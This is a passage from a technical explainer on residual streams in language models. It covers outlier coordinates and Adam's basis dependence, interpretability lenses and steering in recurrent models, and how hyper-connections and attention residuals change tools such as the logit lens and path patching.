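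One explanation is that normalization makes it hard for a model to cancel an old feature but easy to drown it out with slightly larger new ones. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) treats the growth as a defect of the architecture and describes it as proportional to the number of layers rather than exponential. According to the paper, the growth buries early information and forces later layers to produce larger and larger outputs to have any influence, which can make training unstable.

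### Why no coordinate should be special

The quarter turn in the first section left the toy model's logits unchanged, and the same holds for any rotation R of the stream, because the matrices that read from it can undo R:

(W_I R⁻¹)(R x) = W_I x

Without normalization, this works for any invertible matrix. With RMS normalization, R has to preserve length, as rotations do.

Layer normalization slightly breaks the rotational symmetry because it first subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which depends on the choice of axes. For example, a quarter turn takes (1, 7) to (−7, 1). Their averages are 4 and −3, and subtracting them gives (−3, 3) and (−4, 4), which have different lengths.

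If training picked one of the rotated versions at random, a strong feature would spread over all the coordinates, and each would get about 1/√d of its size, or roughly 3% in a stream of 1,280 dimensions. But Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. The two entries with very high variance that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia 12B look like the same phenomenon.

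### Anthropic's search for the cause

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated what breaks the stream's rotational symmetry. They used a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream, and counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions had at least one outlier across 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

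They also measured kurtosis, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few entries are extreme. For example, a vector with one nonzero entry out of 100 has a kurtosis of 98. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like samples from a normal distribution, so a stream without special coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's stream had a kurtosis far above 3, but this fell to almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the same activations, so the extreme values line up with the coordinate axes.

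The first experiment tested normalization by replacing layer normalization with an RMS version that has a single gain for all coordinates and therefore works identically in any rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Numerical precision could also explain why a model keeps its large features in coordinates of their own. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from this separation. If so, rotating the coordinates of a trained model should hurt its performance. A random rotation raised the loss only slightly, by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

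Precision could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the components. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other a different rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. With the shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the components' coordinates. With separate rotations, only small traces remained. The outliers therefore seem to come from many layers computing in the same coordinates, rather than from anything the stream needs in order to carry information.

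The remaining candidate was Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 1, Adam moves both by about the same amount, while plain gradient descent moves the first ten times as far. If we rotated the axes so that one pointed along the gradient, Adam would move along that axis alone instead of about equally along the original two. Its path through training therefore depends on the axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah blamed Adam only provisionally because they had reached that explanation by elimination.

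In a direct comparison, kurtosis rose more than 100 above the normal value in a 12-million-parameter model trained with Adam, but stayed at about the normal value when the same model was trained with plain gradient descent and momentum. The model is very small, partly because gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, but the difference is hard to explain by anything other than the optimizer.

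*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that swapping coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect how Adam trains, but a general rotation does. In one experiment, two changes of basis moved the parameters by nearly the same amount, but only the general rotation changed the matrix Adam produced, by about a third of its size.

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating the parameter space makes Adam train worse, especially when the rotation mixes parameters from different layers. Anthropic's rotated models learned normally, but Anthropic rotated only the stream's coordinates, which is a much narrower change than mixing unrelated weights.

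The symmetry argument still holds, since rotated versions of a model compute the same function, as the test on the finished model confirmed. But the expectation about trained models also assumed that training favors none of these versions, and Adam violates that assumption. For interpretability, the main practical risk is that a few outlier coordinates can dominate vector lengths and cosine similarities. A large coordinate isn't necessarily meaningful, so the outliers are a poor reason to interpret the stream one coordinate at a time.

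### Recurrent models that keep the addition

If the tools for reading the stream rely on residual addition rather than attention, they should work on models that have residual addition but no attention. Paulo and colleagues tested this on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures. Both carry information from token to token in a fixed-size state instead of looking back at every earlier position, but they still add each layer's output to a residual stream.

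The lenses transferred well. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly showed the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both and the input token drops out of its top predictions almost at once.

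Contrastive activation addition also worked, but somewhat less strongly. It changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba-2.8B and 0.20 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. At 7 billion parameters, steering had smaller but more consistent effects in RWKV than in Llama 2. For sycophancy and refusal, it had little effect in several of the models.

Adding a vector to the recurrent state also steered the model. Adding the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV's state made it tell a story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

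### Several streams with mixing

Changing the addition itself has larger consequences. Researchers at ByteDance proposed one such change in *Hyper-Connections* (2024), which replaces the single stream with n parallel ones, typically four. Let X_l be a matrix whose n rows are the streams at layer l. Then

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

The weights in A_l combine the streams into one input vector for the layer F_l, C_l determines how much of the layer's output goes to each stream, and B_l mixes the streams. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual connection. The model calculates part of each weight from the current input, so the weights differ from token to token.

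Repeated substitution still gives a sum with one term per layer, but each term now includes a factor of B from every later layer. These factors compound, so a gain of only 1.2 per layer would grow to about 3,000 after 44 layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured gains that high in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose loss jumped partway through training.

Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires the entries of B_l to be nonnegative and each row and column to sum to 1. To get such a matrix, the model makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. Suppose two streams hold 4 and 0, and each keeps three quarters of its own content and takes a quarter of the other's. They then hold 3 and 1, so the total is still 4 and the difference between them has halved.

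This version reduced the largest gain to about 1.6. The 27-billion-parameter model's final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary connections, and its score on the reasoning benchmark BBH rose from 43.8 to 51.0. Training took 6.7% longer with four streams. DeepSeek, where Xie and colleagues work, then used the method in two released models with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

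The constraint also preserves a form of additivity. Because the columns of B_l add up to 1, mixing can't change the total of the streams, which I'll write s_l. If c_l is the sum of the write weights in C_l, then

s_{l+1} = s_l + c_l F_l(A_l X_l)

The total of the streams behaves like an ordinary residual stream in which each layer's output has its own weight. But layers read weighted combinations of the streams, so the total doesn't determine what a later layer receives.

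The older tools need adjusting to match:

- For the logit lens, one has to combine the streams into a single vector before decoding, and different combinations can give different readings.
- In path patching, one has to multiply the sender's change by the weights along the path. The patch can also alter those weights, unless one holds them fixed.
- A steering vector added equally to every stream passes through the mixing unchanged, because the rows of B_l add up to 1. A vector added to one stream gradually spreads to the others.

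Without the constraint, mixing could amplify or shrink the steering vector too.

It is unclear whether models need the mixing. In Xie and colleagues' tests, mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total improvement in loss. But *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites later findings that removing it largely preserves a model's quality, and proposes a simpler design with an additive structure. If B_l leaves every stream unchanged, each stream is again a running sum of weighted contributions.

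Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested what the separate streams do. They point out that most interpretability methods implicitly assume a single stream. They trained a model with 781 million parameters and four constrained streams, set two of the streams to zero at a given layer, and measured how much the predictions changed. With the mixing weights held fixed, restoring one of the two streams undid between 58% and 84% of that change on average, depending on the pair.

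The streams therefore overlap a good deal, but they aren't interchangeable. When streams 1 and 3 were missing, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 undid 67%, even though the two held similar representations. This result comes from one fairly weak model, which answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, and zeroing a stream may itself cause some of the damage. The overlap might also depend on training. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) gives different streams different training objectives.

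### Layers that choose what to read

Attention residuals, which the Kimi Team developed at the Chinese company Moonshot, go further. Each layer forms its own weighted average of everything that came before:

h_l = α_{0→l} v_0 + α_{1→l} v_1 + … + α_{l−1→l} v_{l−1}

Here v_0 is the embedding, v_i is the output of layer i, and attention and feed-forward parts count as separate layers. To get the weights, the model takes the dot product of a learned vector w_l with each normalized output and applies softmax, so the weights add up to 1. Although w_l is the same for every token, the weights vary with the text because the outputs do.

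If the toy model's feed-forward layer gives a weight of ¼ to the embedding (1, 0) and ¾ to the attention head's output (0, 2), it reads (¼, 1½). A later layer could weight the same two vectors differently. An explainer also called *Attention Residuals* notes that the learned vectors start at zero, which gives all earlier outputs equal weight. The average is then the ordinary sum divided by the number of terms, and normalization cancels the division. So the model starts training with the equivalent of a plain residual stream and moves away from it.

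Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large models. The block version therefore sums outputs as usual within each block of layers and applies the learned weights only to the embedding, the completed blocks and the current partial sum. Using about eight blocks kept most of the benefit. The Kimi Team found that this version matched the loss of ordinary models trained with 1.25 times as much computation. In a 48-billion-parameter model, it also kept the size of the layers' outputs bounded across depth.

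Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses attention residuals. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the company released the model's weights in July 2026 and those of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version of attention residuals.

With attention residuals, later layers no longer all read the same vector. The input to the final readout is still a weighted sum, so direct logit attribution works if one records the weights. The logit lens is harder to justify because a middle layer's input is a mixture suited to that layer, not an unfinished version of the final sum. A steering vector added to one layer's input affects later layers only through that layer's output. To make it persist, one must add it to a stored output or a block's sum, and later layers may then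 give that source more or less weight.

Path patching becomes simpler in one respect because every layer forms its own average, so researchers can change what one layer receives from another without changing any other layer's input. But changing an output can also change its weight in that average, and therefore the weights of all the other outputs.

This change also preserves the rotation symmetry. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* proves that one can rotate such a model so that its learned vectors w_l use only a few coordinates, without changing its output. In six trained models, the rotation changed every logit by less than 10⁻¹². The paper also proposes training models that calculate the weights from a fixed subset of coordinates. That would build a difference between coordinates into the architecture, whatever the training algorithm.

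Attention residuals make it possible to see directly how much weight each layer gives to each source. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether these weights show what matters. The test model had 600 million parameters and 28 transformer layers in eight blocks, and its task was to look up a value in a short list and choose it from four options. Javadov removed one kind of source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and measured the drop in the right answer's log-probability:

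| Source | Average weight, attention | Drop when removed | Average weight, feed-forward | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Latest completed block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

Feed-forward layers gave the current block more than twice as much weight as the embedding, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current block. This is perhaps unsurprising, since nearly all of the damage came from the early layers, where few other sources exist. The latest completed block had some weight everywhere, but removing it had almost no measurable effect, though other sources may have replaced it.

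Javadov also loaded an ordinary model into the same software, which assigned it weights by a fixed formula. These weights looked like a routing pattern but contained no information about the model.
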